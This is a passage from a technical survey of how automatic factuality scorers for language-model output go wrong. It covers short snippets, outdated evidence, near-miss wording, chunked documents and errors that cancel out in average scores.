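GPT-5.4 gave the soundest explanations but still missed about three quarters of the errors, which suggests that poor evidence limited it more than poor reasoning did. It caught the same number of errors at its highest reasoning setting as at its lowest, despite using eight times as many reasoning tokens. Medical training may have helped a little, since MedGemma caught twice as many errors as Gemma 3, but that was still only 14 of the 86.

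GPT-5.4's most common fault was going beyond the evidence, which it did in 6.4% of its explanations, compared with 22.1% for Gemma 3. This fault includes treating a passage as a refutation when it doesn't contradict the claim. A verifier can therefore confuse "not found" with "false" even when it has a separate label for missing evidence.

Mistral Small 3 found the most errors despite its weak explanations. Of the 55 sentences it flagged, 30 contained errors, compared with about 21 (38%) expected from random guessing. This suggests that its result was not mostly due to lucky guessing, as Huang, Dai and colleagues believe it was. Its lead over GPT-5.4 is uncertain, because the difference in recall wasn't statistically significant.

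The judgments of the explanations are less reliable than those of the passages. Claude and the human annotators agreed on 80% of labels, but most of the listed errors are rare, so the two would often agree by chance. After correction for chance, agreement was 0.57 overall and only 0.26 for evidence selection, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Snippets and full pages

Even when a search finds the right page, VeriScore's snippets may leave out the part that would settle a claim, whereas FaStfact reads the whole page.

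One setting in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) gives the model extracts from up to ten pages, each limited to 600 characters, or roughly 100 words. The prompt tells the model not to use outside knowledge, so if the extracts omit the sentence that settles a claim, the correct answer is "not enough information", even though the full page contains that sentence.

Adding more search results has diminishing returns. Song and colleagues' annotators judged that the first result supported or contradicted the claim 35.6% of the time. This fell to between 27.0% and 29.2% for the sixth to ninth results, and to 13.3% for the tenth. These figures count each result separately, so they don't show how often a lower result settled a claim that earlier results had not.

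### A label for missing evidence

The most direct remedy is to separate "refuted" from "not found". *LLMpedia* (2026), which turns a language model's knowledge into encyclopedia articles, uses three verdicts: supported, refuted and insufficient. A claim counts as refuted only if the evidence contains a statement incompatible with it, such as a founding date of 1920 when the claim gives 1850. According to the paper, a judge without this rule may treat missing evidence as refutation and overcount false claims.

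Other systems classify these cases differently. *ElementCheck* labels claims with either missing or conflicting evidence "not enough evidence". *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) keeps conflicting evidence separate. It also has the verifier estimate how much of the claim the evidence covers, and allows "supported" only for full coverage. The seven claims with conflicting results in the VeriScore sample would therefore get different labels in these two systems.

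With separate labels, a scorer also needs a rule for calculating the total. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) proposes four rates. The first three are shares of all the claims evaluated, including those with no evidence attached:

support rate = supported claims / all claims

coverage = claims with usable evidence / all claims

missing-binding rate = claims with no evidence attached / all claims

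conditional support rate = supported claims / claims with usable evidence

If the inconclusive claims in the VeriScore sample count as having no usable evidence, the support rate is 176/320 = 55%, coverage is 185/320 = 58%, and the conditional support rate is 176/185 = 95%. The conditional rate is misleading on its own, because a model could keep it high by adding obscure claims that nobody can check. *KLM* therefore treats the support rate as the main measure and always reports the conditional rate alongside coverage.

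A third label also makes the verifier's task harder. Song and colleagues tried a three-way prompt in 2024, but the models did worse with it than with two labels. Newer models may do better, though the medical study found that they still sometimes label a claim as refuted when the evidence doesn't address it.

### Larger collections and repeated searches

In the earlier formula, a larger evidence collection can raise both c, the share of true claims found to have support, and a, the share of false claims that seem to have support. For biographies, web searches supported many claims that Wikipedia didn't, and annotators agreed with nearly all of the acceptances they checked. In the medical study, searching more widely didn't catch any more errors. Biographies may benefit more because web pages often state names and dates directly, while medical claims depend on details such as the dose and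 the patient.

VeriScore and the medical system both use the claim itself as the search query, which can favour pages that share its wording. Searching again with different queries could find evidence that the first search missed, but it involves the same trade-off, because each search is also another chance of finding misleading support.

Suppose, as before, that 90% of claims are true. Each search finds support for a true claim 40% of the time and misleading support for a false claim 5% of the time. If the scorer makes up to five independent searches and stops as soon as it finds support, the results are:

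| | One search | Up to five searches |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 40% | 92% |
| False claims accepted | 5% | 23% |
| Precision reported | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| Unsupported claims that are false | 15% | 53% |

The reported precision is now much closer to the true 0.90, and an unsupported claim is much more likely to be false. But the scorer also accepts more than four times as many false claims. Real searches are not independent, so these changes would probably be smaller.

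A scorer could reduce false acceptances by also searching for contradictions after it finds support. In the dizziness example, searching for the definition of orthostatic hypotension would be more useful than searching again for the claim's own words. Huang, Dai and colleagues suggest using search agents that check their results against the paper's list of retrieval errors, and having medical experts review uncertain cases where a mistake could cause serious harm. They have not yet tested either idea.

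## Outdated facts and evidence of the wrong date

Evidence that matches a claim word for word can still mislead a scorer if it describes a different year. In an invented example, Ada Brandt became chief executive of the shipping company Norline in March 2021, left in June 2024, and has chaired a port authority since September 2024. In October 2026, one language model writes "Ada Brandt is the chief executive of Norline" and another writes "Ada Brandt chairs the port authority." The first claim has been false for more than two years, and the second is true.

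FActScore would check both claims against Brandt's page in its copy of Wikipedia from 1 April 2023. Brandt was running Norline on that day and didn't yet have the port job. FActScore would therefore accept the false claim and reject the true one, even if the verifier read the page perfectly.

VeriScore would search Google in October 2026, so its verdict depends on which pages the search returns. Because the query is the claim itself, the 2021 announcement of Brandt's appointment may rank high. If all the results are that old, the false claim passes VeriScore too.

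More generally, suppose that something is true from day s until day u. A model writes about it on day t, and the scorer's evidence dates from an earlier day e. Then the scorer can go wrong in two ways:

- It accepts an outdated claim if s ≤ e < u ≤ t, meaning that the fact stopped being true between the evidence and the text.
- It rejects a current claim if e < s ≤ t < u, meaning that the fact became true in between.

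Most claims in a biography are about past events, such as a birth or a prize, and don't go out of date. If 3 of a response's 30 claims describe the present, wrong verdicts on all three would change its precision by at most 10 percentage points. The effect would be larger in an answer about current prices or office-holders.

### How claims lose their dates

FActScore's decomposition prompt includes a sentence about an actress who "currently stars in" *Love and Destiny*, a series that premiered in 2019. The sample answer moves the premiere to a separate claim, so the claim "She currently stars in Love and Destiny" has no date. Another sample claim is "Michael Collins is retired." Collins, the Apollo 11 astronaut, died in 2021, two years before the paper appeared.

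Min and colleagues told human annotators to read each claim in the context of its sentence. If a text says that Marie Curie was at the Sorbonne when she won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, the claim that she was at the Sorbonne counts as supported only if she was there at the time. Annotators also had to reject a claim that Liz Taylor and Richard Burton divorced, unless the text later mentioned that the couple remarried. The automatic verifier receives only the claim and the retrieved passages, so it could easily accept both claims.

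VeriScore's extractor is supposed to add times and places where a claim needs them, but it can only take them from the question or the response, and text in the present tense often contains no date. One of the prompt's examples of a good claim is that something "has existed for 161 years", which stays true for only a year.

The verifier's published instructions tell it to consider whether the source is trustworthy, but they don't give today's date or tell it to prefer newer pages. The search snippets it reads may not include dates either. *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* (2025) points out that fact-checking datasets made from short web extracts often lack time expressions that appear in the full pages.

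### When old and new pages disagree

FActScore has no rule for conflicting evidence because it assumes that its source is consistent. A snapshot holds only one version of each page, so old and new facts clash mainly when an editor updates one passage and forgets another. When that happens, the verifier must still label the claim "True" or "False", and the score doesn't show that the evidence conflicted.

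Song and colleagues define a claim as inconclusive if one search result supports some part of it and another contradicts the same part. VeriScore counts inconclusive claims as unsupported. If a search for Brandt's old job returns both the 2021 announcement and a 2024 article about her successor, Omar Reyes, VeriScore correctly counts the outdated claim as unsupported.

But the rule doesn't depend on which page is newer. If a model writes "Omar Reyes is the chief executive of Norline", the 2024 article supports the claim and an old page that names Brandt contradicts it, so this true claim is also inconclusive. The table shows the likely verdicts, assuming the verifier follows its rule.

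| Claim in October 2026 | True? | Snapshot from April 2023 | Search returns only old pages | Search returns old and new pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt is chief executive of Norline | No | Supported | Supported | Unsupported |
| Reyes is chief executive of Norline | Yes | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Brandt chairs the port authority | Yes | Unsupported | Unsupported | Supported |

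Song and colleagues' annotators found such conflicts for only seven of the 320 claims in the sample described earlier. Outdated evidence could still be common, because old pages usually agree with each other, and an annotator who saw only those pages would also mark the outdated claim as supported.

No published study seems to measure how often FActScore, SAFE or VeriScore accepts outdated claims. The argument that they do is so far based on how the scorers work, and the closest experiments test related tasks.

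### Experiments with outdated evidence

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a model reads old and new evidence together. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June 2024 onwards to find facts that had changed, then had a language model write a question about each change. Each question came with a current answer, an outdated answer and a passage for each. They used 10,000 of the 96,124 questions for testing.

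In one test, the models read a passage with the current answer and two related passages that didn't answer the question. In another, the outdated passage replaced one of the two related passages. The table gives the share of wrong or misleading answers, not counting those where the model said it didn't know.

| Model | Without the outdated passage | With the outdated passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.3% | 14.1% |
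| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.1% | 19.9% |

The models still gave wrong answers even though the prompt included the current date and the date of each passage, and told them to prioritise the newest information. Their error rates also depended on the order of the passages. Llama 70B gave wrong answers 8.9% of the time when the newest passage came first and 19.5% when it came last, while Qwen did worse when the newest passage came first (34.7%) than when it came last (11.7%).

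The models often gave a confident wrong answer when a search found only the outdated passage, but were more likely to abstain when it found neither passage. Current models would probably do better than these, which date from 2024, but some scorers still use small verifiers, such as the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B in VeriScore's open version. A verifier also has an easier task in one respect, since it can reject a claim without deciding which passage is current.

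A scorer that uses a fixed source can also penalise a model for a correct claim that is newer than the source. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) took the questions whose answers can change over time from five factuality benchmarks released between 2017 and 2023. They compared the benchmarks' answers with those an automatic system found on the web in July 2025. Between 24% and 64% of the benchmark answers no longer matched.

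The highest figure, 64%, comes from BoolQ and needs caution. BoolQ's questions have yes-or-no answers, so even random answers would match about half the time, and ageing alone is unlikely to have reversed that many of the dataset's answers. The automatic search also made mistakes, and a manual check of 105 answers found about 90% to be accurate.

Depending on the benchmark, 17% to 24% of GPT-4o-mini's answers to these questions agreed with the web but not with the old answer key. A scorer that uses an old Wikipedia snapshot could penalise up-to-date claims in the same way.

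Jiang and colleagues also tested the effect of giving models BoolQ's original passages. Qwen 2.5 7B matched the current answers 2.7 points more often than the old ones without the passages, but 12.2 points less often with them. Some of this shift reflects accurate reading, because the old answers came from those passages. But a verifier that uses an old snapshot also reads outdated text, and can favor old answers for the same reason.

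### The same text on different days

A scorer that uses live search avoids a fixed cut-off, but its score for the same text can change over time. *EverydayBench* (2026) tests AI agents on everyday online tasks and checks their claims against the live pages they cite. The mean score for one fixed set of outputs fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and to 61.4% after 30 days.

Random variation in the judge probably explains little of this drop. When the judge scored another fixed set of outputs five times, the scores ranged from 85.5% to 86.3%. *EverydayBench* treats the decline as useful information, because a user who acts on an old price or an expired booking slot will have a problem. But when someone compares two language models, the one scored a month later could look worse only because of the delay.

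Search results can change a lot without changing the verdicts as much. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) repeated searches after about three months for 2,000 questions from two older benchmarks, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The overlap between the old and new top three pages, ignoring their order, was 0.47 for TriviaQA and 0.40 for HotpotQA, where 1 means all three pages are the same and 0.5 means two are. The error rate of the system that judged the answers stayed below the chosen limit with the new results, even though its acceptance thresholds had been set using the old ones.

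These findings are compatible, because different pages can agree on a settled fact, while a price listed on a single page can change from one day to the next. How far a factuality score drifts therefore depends largely on how many of the claims describe things that change.

A difference in dates can also affect comparisons between sources. Amatya and colleagues found that precision fell with a 2023 copy of Wikipedia. Part of that fall may come from the copy's age as well as from gaps in its coverage.

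### Dating each claim

The simplest remedy is to tell the verifier when the claim was made. The prompts in *TSVer* (2025), a benchmark for checking claims against statistics over time, do this. A scorer could give the verifier the date of the response, so that if a response from October 2026 says "Brandt is the chief executive", the verifier checks whether Brandt was the chief executive in that month.

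A date would also expose some errors without any search. PerplexityAI falsely dated Glover Teixeira's citizenship to 25 November 2023, which was still in the future when Min and colleagues' annotators finished work around April 2023.

Only some claims need a date. *TEMPO* (2026) checks whether a forecasting model has used information from after its cut-off date. It splits the model's reasoning into atomic claims, separates events and measurements from background facts and definitions, and searches for the date each event or measurement first became public. A factuality scorer could use a similar classification to find the claims that can go out of date. But it would also need the date a fact stopped being true, which the announcement of Brandt's appointment can't provide.

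Adding dates to claims could also make the verifier reject more true ones. Strictly, a page from 2021 can't support any claim about October 2026, even if Brandt still has the job. The verifier would need a recent page, or a rule for how long to assume that someone stays in a post.

### Filtering evidence by date

A scorer could instead give more weight to recent pages. *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* (2026), a paper on detecting fake news, cites earlier work in which ranking evidence by date improved the verification of time-sensitive claims. But Ouyang and colleagues found a cost when they tried it in their search engine:

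| Top five results include | Ordinary ranking | Ranking that favours recent pages |
|---|---|---|
| A document with the current answer | 87.1% | 70.2% |
| A document with the outdated answer | 88.4% | 49.5% |

Favouring recent pages removed many outdated documents, but also some that were still correct. This test may be harder than ordinary web search, because most of the outdated documents were earlier versions of the same articles.

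A filter should also depend on the claim. The 2021 announcement is excellent evidence that Brandt was appointed in March 2021, but poor evidence that she is chief executive now. Publication dates can also mislead, because an article from May 2024 might announce that she will leave in June. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) records the date an event was announced separately from the date it happened. It also rejects evidence first published after a cut-off date, to keep later knowledge out of its forecasting tests.

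### Storing the evidence

Saving search results lets other researchers repeat the scoring with the same evidence. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark for dangerous scientific content, uses Serper, the same search service as VeriScore. It excludes pages published after 15 April 2026, and it saves and releases the complete response to every search. Liu and colleagues store whole web pages for the same reason.

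The date limit keeps out newer pages but not outdated ones. If the 2021 announcement misleads the verifier once, a stored copy can mislead it every time.

Copyright can prevent researchers from sharing what they store. *FVA-RAG* (2025) also uses saved search results, but doesn't publish them because they contain other people's text. Instead, it publishes the files' sizes and digital fingerprints, which let someone who already has a file confirm that it's the right one but can't be used to rebuild it.

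Stored evidence also goes out of date, just as a Wikipedia snapshot does, so a scorer should report the date of its evidence alongside the date of the text. *ChurnBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that rely on saved data, fixes both the date of the data and the date of the questions, and treats the gap between them as something to measure. The gap between FActScore's snapshot and a text from October 2026 is three and a half years. If chief executives stay for five years on average and are equally likely to leave at any time, about half of those in office on the snapshot's date (1 − e^(−3.5/5) ≈ 50%) would have left by October 2026.

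## Wrong verdicts when the evidence is at hand

PerplexityAI wrote that the baseball player Eric Hacker "was named the International League Pitcher of the Year". According to Wikipedia, he was Pitcher of the Week. The claim is complete, and one sentence in the source is enough to refute it, but the verifier can still mark it as supported.

### Near misses

The Hacker claim comes from the sample mentioned earlier, in which Min and colleagues sorted 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims by type of error. Ten of them (33%) contradicted a single Wikipedia sentence in a word, name, number or date. Another of the ten gave the wrong year for Glover Teixeira's citizenship.

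Three more claims contradicted a single sentence less obviously. One said that William Waldegrave's grandfather was James II. The Wikipedia sentence mentions an earlier member of the family, James Waldegrave, whose grandfather was James II. Matching the names is not enough, so a verifier has to work out whom "whose" refers to.

A search for evidence on near misses like these usually finds the text that refutes them. The Hacker claim shares most of its words with the source sentence about his award, so a search is likely to find that sentence. But the same overlap can mislead the verifier, because the player, the league and the type of award all match and only one word is wrong. A wholly invented award would match less of the source.

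Human annotators found these near misses, so the sample shows the kinds of errors a verifier has to catch but doesn't show whether an automatic verifier missed them. The sample is also small. Word-level contradictions made up 10 of the 30 cases, so their true share among PerplexityAI's unsupported claims could be anywhere from about a fifth to a half.

FActScore's optional check on wording may miss this kind of error. It hides each word of the claim in turn, estimates how probable that word is given the source text, and averages the results. "Year" should get a low probability, but if the other ten words in the Hacker claim each get 0.90 and "Year" gets 0.05, the average falls only from 0.90 to 0.82.

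In Min and colleagues' tests, adding this check to a small Llama verifier lowered its score for ChatGPT's biographies from 75.4% to 58.7%, close to the human score of 58.3%. For PerplexityAI's biographies, it lowered the score from 71.6%, which nearly matched the human score of 71.5%, to 61.6%. The check made the verifier stricter, but these totals don't show whether it caught the near misses.

### Copied wording and paraphrase

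Later experiments show more directly how wording affects verdicts. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five verifiers on 11 datasets of summaries, answers based on retrieved documents, and other model output. Each verifier had to decide whether a document fully supported a claim. The verifiers were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three smaller models trained for this task. Human labels provided the correct answers.

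To measure overlap in wording, the researchers used ROUGE-2 precision:

ROUGE-2 precision = (pairs of adjacent words in the claim that also occur in the document) / (all pairs of adjacent words in the claim)

The Hacker claim has ten such pairs. If the source said "Eric Hacker was named the International League Pitcher of the Week", every pair except "the Year" would match, so the false claim would score 0.90. The true paraphrase "Hacker won the league's weekly award for pitching" would score 0.

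The verifiers did worst on unsupported claims that shared many words with the document and on supported claims that used different words. They caught only about half of the first kind in summaries and long answers, and they tended to reject the second kind. A language model that copies its source and changes one detail could therefore score higher than one that explains the source accurately in its own words.

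Overlap may not be the only cause, because an unsupported claim that closely follows its source often contains a small error, which would be hard to spot anyway. But Godbole and Jia also cite Ramprasad and Wallace, who found that people can manipulate such verifiers with edits that leave a claim's meaning unchanged. This suggests that wording has an effect of its own.

### Similar accuracy, different verdicts

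The two best verifiers, GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, had almost the same average balanced accuracy (76.2% and 77.4%) but often rejected different claims. Godbole and Jia measured the overlap by dividing the number of claims that both rejected by the number that at least one rejected. For example, if each verifier rejects 100 claims and 60 of these are the same, the overlap is 60/140, or 43%. The overlap was below 50% on 5 of the 14 datasets (11 originally, one of which they split into four) and below 65% on 9.

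Balanced accuracy can hide such differences because it averages the share of supported claims a scorer accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. On ExpertQA, a set of long answers, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones. Bespoke-MiniCheck accepted about 53% and rejected about 68%. Their balanced accuracies were therefore almost the same, even though GPT-4 Turbo was more lenient.

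The choice of verifier also affects the total score. On a set of dialogue summaries, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the best system's error rate by 12.3 points, while another verifier with the same balanced accuracy overestimated it by 11.2 points.

A simple repair is to change how confident a verifier must be before it accepts a claim. The researchers chose this threshold using human-labelled output from one language model, then tested it on output from five others. On average, the gap between estimated and true error rates fell from 14.4 to 3.4 points on one dataset and from 15.4 to 6.0 on another. The threshold makes totals more accurate because wrongly accepted claims offset wrongly rejected ones, but it doesn't help the verifier distinguish a slightly wrong claim from a correct paraphrase.

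### Evidence in distant parts of a source

Some verifiers can't read a long document at once, so they divide it into chunks and accept a claim if any one chunk supports it. They can wrongly reject a claim that depends on two distant passages. Suppose page 2 of a report gives the date of a fire and page 9 gives the date of the inspector's resignation. No single chunk supports "The inspector resigned a month after the fire", even though the report as a whole does.

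Godbole and Jia tested the effect by running Bespoke-MiniCheck on the same documents whole and in chunks of about 500 tokens. They focused on claims whose word pairs didn't all appear in one chunk. On 8 of 11 datasets, chunking changed more than 10% of the verdicts on these claims from supported to unsupported. It changed fewer than 5% the other way.

FActScore avoids part of this problem by giving the verifier five passages together, but both relevant passages have to be among the five. Smaller claims need less evidence each, but splitting the sentence about the inspector would lose the link between the two dates.

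Giving the verifier more to read can also worsen its verdicts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* tested six language models on 1,913 claims from answers to Japanese questions about misleading information. The models scored lower when they had to find the relevant content in longer or multiple sources. All six were also less accurate on claims that directly answered the question, such as whether an ambulance is free in Japan, than on claims that added background.

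### Complete evidence and a wrong verdict

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) traces the evidence for 293 claims from the collection to the final verdict, to separate search failures from judgment failures. The claims came from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, which are based on Wikipedia, and AVeriTeC, which contains real-world claims. The verifier was the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5.

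The researchers first ran the test on small collections that held only evidence chosen by the benchmarks' annotators, then on the full collections, an entire Wikipedia snapshot and thousands of archived web pages. The table shows the errors on claims for which the benchmarks list evidence.

| Where the evidence was when the error occurred | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from the collection | 0 | 37 |
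| In the collection, but not found by the search | 0 | 28 |
| Found, but not passed to the verifier | 2 | 3 |
| Complete and in front of the verifier | 56 | 20 |
| Not applicable, because the system failed to finish properly | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

With the small collections, 56 of the 62 errors occurred even though the verifier had all the listed evidence. That share is high partly because a search of such small collections could hardly fail. With the full collections, such errors fell to 20, mainly because the verifier received complete evidence for only 115 claims, compared with 226 before.

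The verifier itself doesn't seem to have improved. With the small collections, it was wrong on 23 of the 127 Wikipedia claims that arrived with complete evidence (18%). With the full collections, it was wrong on 20 of 115 claims (17%), and all but six of those claims came from Wikipedia. (For AVeriTeC, "complete" means something weaker in the full collections: at least one passage from each cited page, which may not be the relevant one.)

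In 33 of the 56 wrong verdicts, the system answered "not enough information" when the benchmark's answer was "supported" or "refuted". In 15 of these 33, the verifier itself left the claim undecided. For example, it did not reject the claim that a film was a horror film when the evidence called it science fiction. It also did not divide two numbers to check a percentage, or reject a story that the evidence traced to a satirical website.

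In the other 18 cases, the verifier had chosen a verdict, but the system's checks replaced it. One check, which looked for claims about what someone had said, replaced ten verdicts, seven of which had been correct. In a claim about Nigerian revenue, this check treated the word "states" as a verb of speaking.

Another check compared the verdict with the verifier's assessment of each passage. One claim said that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The verifier correctly assessed the evidence and concluded that the claim was false, but its verdict was "supported". The check detected the contradiction and changed the verdict to "not enough information". The same thing happened with four other false claims. A scorer that used only the verifier's final verdict would have accepted all five.

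VeriScore gives refuted and undecided claims the same label, so some of these errors would not affect its results. At least 18 of the 33 undecided claims were false according to the benchmark, and for those VeriScore would treat "not enough information" as a correct rejection. Only the true claims among the 33 would count as errors.

The full Wikipedia collection also led to the opposite mistake. The benchmark labels 65 of the claims "not enough information". The system got 49 of these right with the small collections but only 14 with the full one, where it usually answered "supported" or "refuted". For 39 of the 65, the small collections had no passage about the claim's subject. Finding a page on the right subject may lead a verifier to give a verdict that the page doesn't justify, as in the medical study described earlier. Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check whether good evidence supported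 the new verdicts, so some of the benchmark's labels may be wrong.

These results come from short, self-contained benchmark claims. Claims extracted from a long answer can be vaguer and may depend on their context. The researchers had also used all 293 claims while developing the system. When they sent the verifier the same 293 requests a second time, 20 of its verdicts changed.

A larger model might not solve the problem. In a separate test, ten models judged the same claims against the same evidence. Each model answered "not enough information" for between 17 and 82 of the 215 claims that the benchmarks label as supported or refuted, and the 9-billion-parameter model did so least often. But the researchers didn't check whether the evidence in this test was complete, so some of those answers may have been reasonable.

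### Too lenient or too strict

Evidence is mixed on whether verifiers more often accept false claims or reject true ones. In 2023, Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT, used as a verifier, mostly erred by accepting false claims. Given retrieved passages, it gave its own biographies a factuality score of 65.1%, compared with 58.3% from human annotators. Without passages, it gave them 90.1%, which suggests that it tended to believe plausible claims.

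In Amatya and colleagues' 2026 audit of 300 claims, VeriScore showed the opposite tendency. It was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Two of the researchers labelled each claim using up to ten search results, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts or using their own knowledge, and the percentages cover the 203 claims on which they agreed. Together with VeriScore's overall accuracy of 84%, these percentages imply about 4 false acceptances and 28 false rejections.

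The two studies differ in several ways, so they don't show that verifiers have become stricter over time. FActScore prompts the model with "True or False?", so the model can rely on knowledge from training. VeriScore rejects a claim unless there is evidence for every part of it. The results on ExpertQA show that two verifiers can also differ in opposite directions on the same claims.

The 97% figure is the share of accepted claims that the evidence supports, not the share of errors that VeriScore catches. The audit started from claims VeriScore had already extracted, so it couldn't include errors lost during splitting or filtering.

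Suppose a text contains 46 checkable statements, 10 of them false. The extractor misses five of the false ones and passes the other 41 statements to the verifier as claims. The verifier accepts 35 claims, 34 of which are true, and rejects six, four of which are false. It is right about 97% of the claims it accepts and 67% of those it rejects, close to the rates in the audit, but the scorer has caught only four of the ten errors.

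The audit has two other limits. The annotators judged claims only against the search results, so if a web page repeated a false claim, they would have counted VeriScore's acceptance as correct. The 203 claims also leave out 58 on which the annotators disagreed, which were probably harder to judge and may include more near misses.

### False support rates of newer verifiers

False acceptances are the more dangerous mistake, and the false support rate measures them directly. Suppose that 80 of a text's 100 claims are supported and the verifier accepts all 80. If its false support rate is 50%, it also accepts 10 of the 20 unsupported claims and reports a precision of 0.90 instead of the correct 0.80.

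A verifier that rejected every claim would have a false support rate of zero, so the rate needs a second measure. Zheng and colleagues use macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. The table gives some of their results on FaStFact-Bench, including VeriScore's for comparison.

| System | Uses search | False support rate | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | No | 89.7% | 54.3% |
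| GPT-4.1 alone | No | 61.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | No | 42.1% | 72.2% |
| VeriScore | Yes | 50.3% | 60.9% |
| FIRE | Yes | 48.1% | 69.3% |
| VeriFastScore | Yes | 36.3% | 65.0% |
| EAVer, based on Qwen3-8B | Yes | 35.9% | 74.1% |

FIRE keeps searching until it can judge a claim. EAVer, the researchers' own system, groups related claims, searches only when its confidence is low, and reuses the evidence it finds. VeriFastScore and EAVer accept unsupported claims at almost the same rate, but VeriFastScore's lower macro-F1 suggests that it rejects more true claims. Even the best of these systems accepts more than a third of the unsupported claims.

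The researchers also designed a training stage for cases where EAVer found enough evidence but gave the wrong verdict. They made 794 pairs of answers with the same claims, searches and evidence, and changed only the incorrect verdicts. About half of the pairs train the model to reject a claim it had accepted, and the rest train it to accept a claim it had rejected. Without this balance, the model could lower its false support rate by rejecting more claims.

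VeriScore's 50% in the test by Zheng and colleagues is much higher than its 7% in the human audit, where annotators judged about 57 of the 203 claims unsupported and VeriScore accepted about four of those. Part of the gap probably comes from what each study counts. The audit used the search results VeriScore had retrieved and kept only claims on which two people agreed, while the test by Zheng and colleagues also counts errors caused by a poor search.

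The test can even count splitting errors as verification errors, because the researchers match extracted claims to human-written ones by similar wording. In the earlier prize example, "She won the prize twice" could match the false claim "She is the only woman to have won the prize twice". If the verifier correctly accepted the shorter claim, the test would record a false acceptance, although the extractor had dropped "only".

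## What the average hides and what training on it rewards

Suppose a text contains 100 claims, 60 of them true. The verifier wrongly accepts 12 of the 40 false claims and wrongly rejects 12 of the 60 true ones. It marks 48 + 12 = 60 claims as supported, so it reports a precision of 0.60, which is correct. But it has missed 30% of the false claims, and 24 of its 100 verdicts are wrong.

In the earlier formula, q was the share of claims that are true, and c and a were the shares of true and false claims that the verifier accepts. The error in the score is

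P − q = (1 − q)a − q(1 − c)

In the example, false acceptances add 0.12 to the score and false rejections subtract 0.12 from it. This balance depends on how accurate the text is. With the same error rates (a = 0.3 and c = 0.8), the verifier would give 0.75 to a text that is 90% true and 0.45 to one that is 30% true. The texts differ by 60 points in accuracy but by only 30 in score.

### FActScore's 2% error rate

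Min and colleagues report an error rate below 2%, which is the gap between the average automatic score and the average human score, so you can infer little from it about how many verdicts were wrong. The table gives the scores from their main estimators, in percent, for biographies by three systems. "Evidence" means retrieved Wikipedia passages, and "wording check" is the optional test described earlier.

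| Estimator | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| Random verdicts | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama, no evidence | 49.6 | 50.5 | 36.8 |
| Wording check alone | 57.3 | 72.0 | 72.9 |
| Llama with evidence | 56.6 | 75.4 | 71.6 |
| Llama with evidence and wording check | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| ChatGPT, no evidence | 82.1 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| ChatGPT with evidence | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
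| ChatGPT with evidence and wording check | 37.3 | 53.6 | 62.8 |

No single estimator stays within two points of the human score for all three systems. The wording check corrects Llama's 17-point overestimate for ChatGPT but makes its score for PerplexityAI too low. Someone scoring a new model without human labels therefore can't know which estimator to trust. Random verdicts come within 7.5 points of the human score for InstructGPT, which is closer than three of the seven real estimators.

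Rankings were more reliable than scores. Min and colleagues recommend running two estimators, ChatGPT with evidence and Llama with both checks, and reporting how well they agree. Across twelve language models and a set of human-written biographies, the two estimators' scores had a correlation of 0.99.

Min and colleagues also measured how well each estimator found individual unsupported claims. On ChatGPT's biographies, ChatGPT with evidence had an F1 of 80.2%, compared with 70.5% for Llama with both checks. ChatGPT's estimate of the overall score was still less accurate than Llama's, because most of its mistakes were false acceptances, while Llama's were split more evenly between false acceptances and false rejections.

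An F1 of 70.5% also gives a rough idea of how many errors Llama missed. If an estimator rejects about as many claims as it should, its F1 is close to the share of unsupported claims that it finds. Llama therefore missed about 30% of them while its total was only 0.4 points off, much like the verifier in the opening example. (The match is approximate, because the F1 test used claims that people had revised.)

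Cancellation does little harm when only the average is needed, but it matters when a program uses the individual verdicts, for example to highlight errors for a reader or to label training data.

### One important error among many claims

Even when every verdict is correct, the average can mislead because it weights all claims equally. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a long answer to the question of how many planets the solar system has. If the answer says nine but gets everything else right, its precision stays high even though it gets the question wrong.

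The test of this effect used 6,733 questions. GPT-4o wrote an answer to each, then made two altered versions of that answer, one without the most important information and one with that information falsified. In one false version, Geronimo belongs to the Sioux instead of the Apache. The table shows the results, in percent, for the 3,000 questions with a single correct answer.

| Measure | Original answer | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
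|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Precision on vital claims | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Recall of vital facts | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0 | 42.2 | 89.5 |

FActScore didn't change when the fact was missing. Falsifying the fact lowered the score by six points, which is about what equal weighting predicts. The answers averaged 22 claims, so one false claim should lower the score by about 4.5 points.

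The other three measures are part of a set called VITAL. GPT-4o labels each claim as vital, okay or less important for answering the question, regardless of whether the claim is true. VITAL's precision measures use only the vital claims. For recall, GPT-4o lists vital facts from source documents and checks which of them the answer contains.

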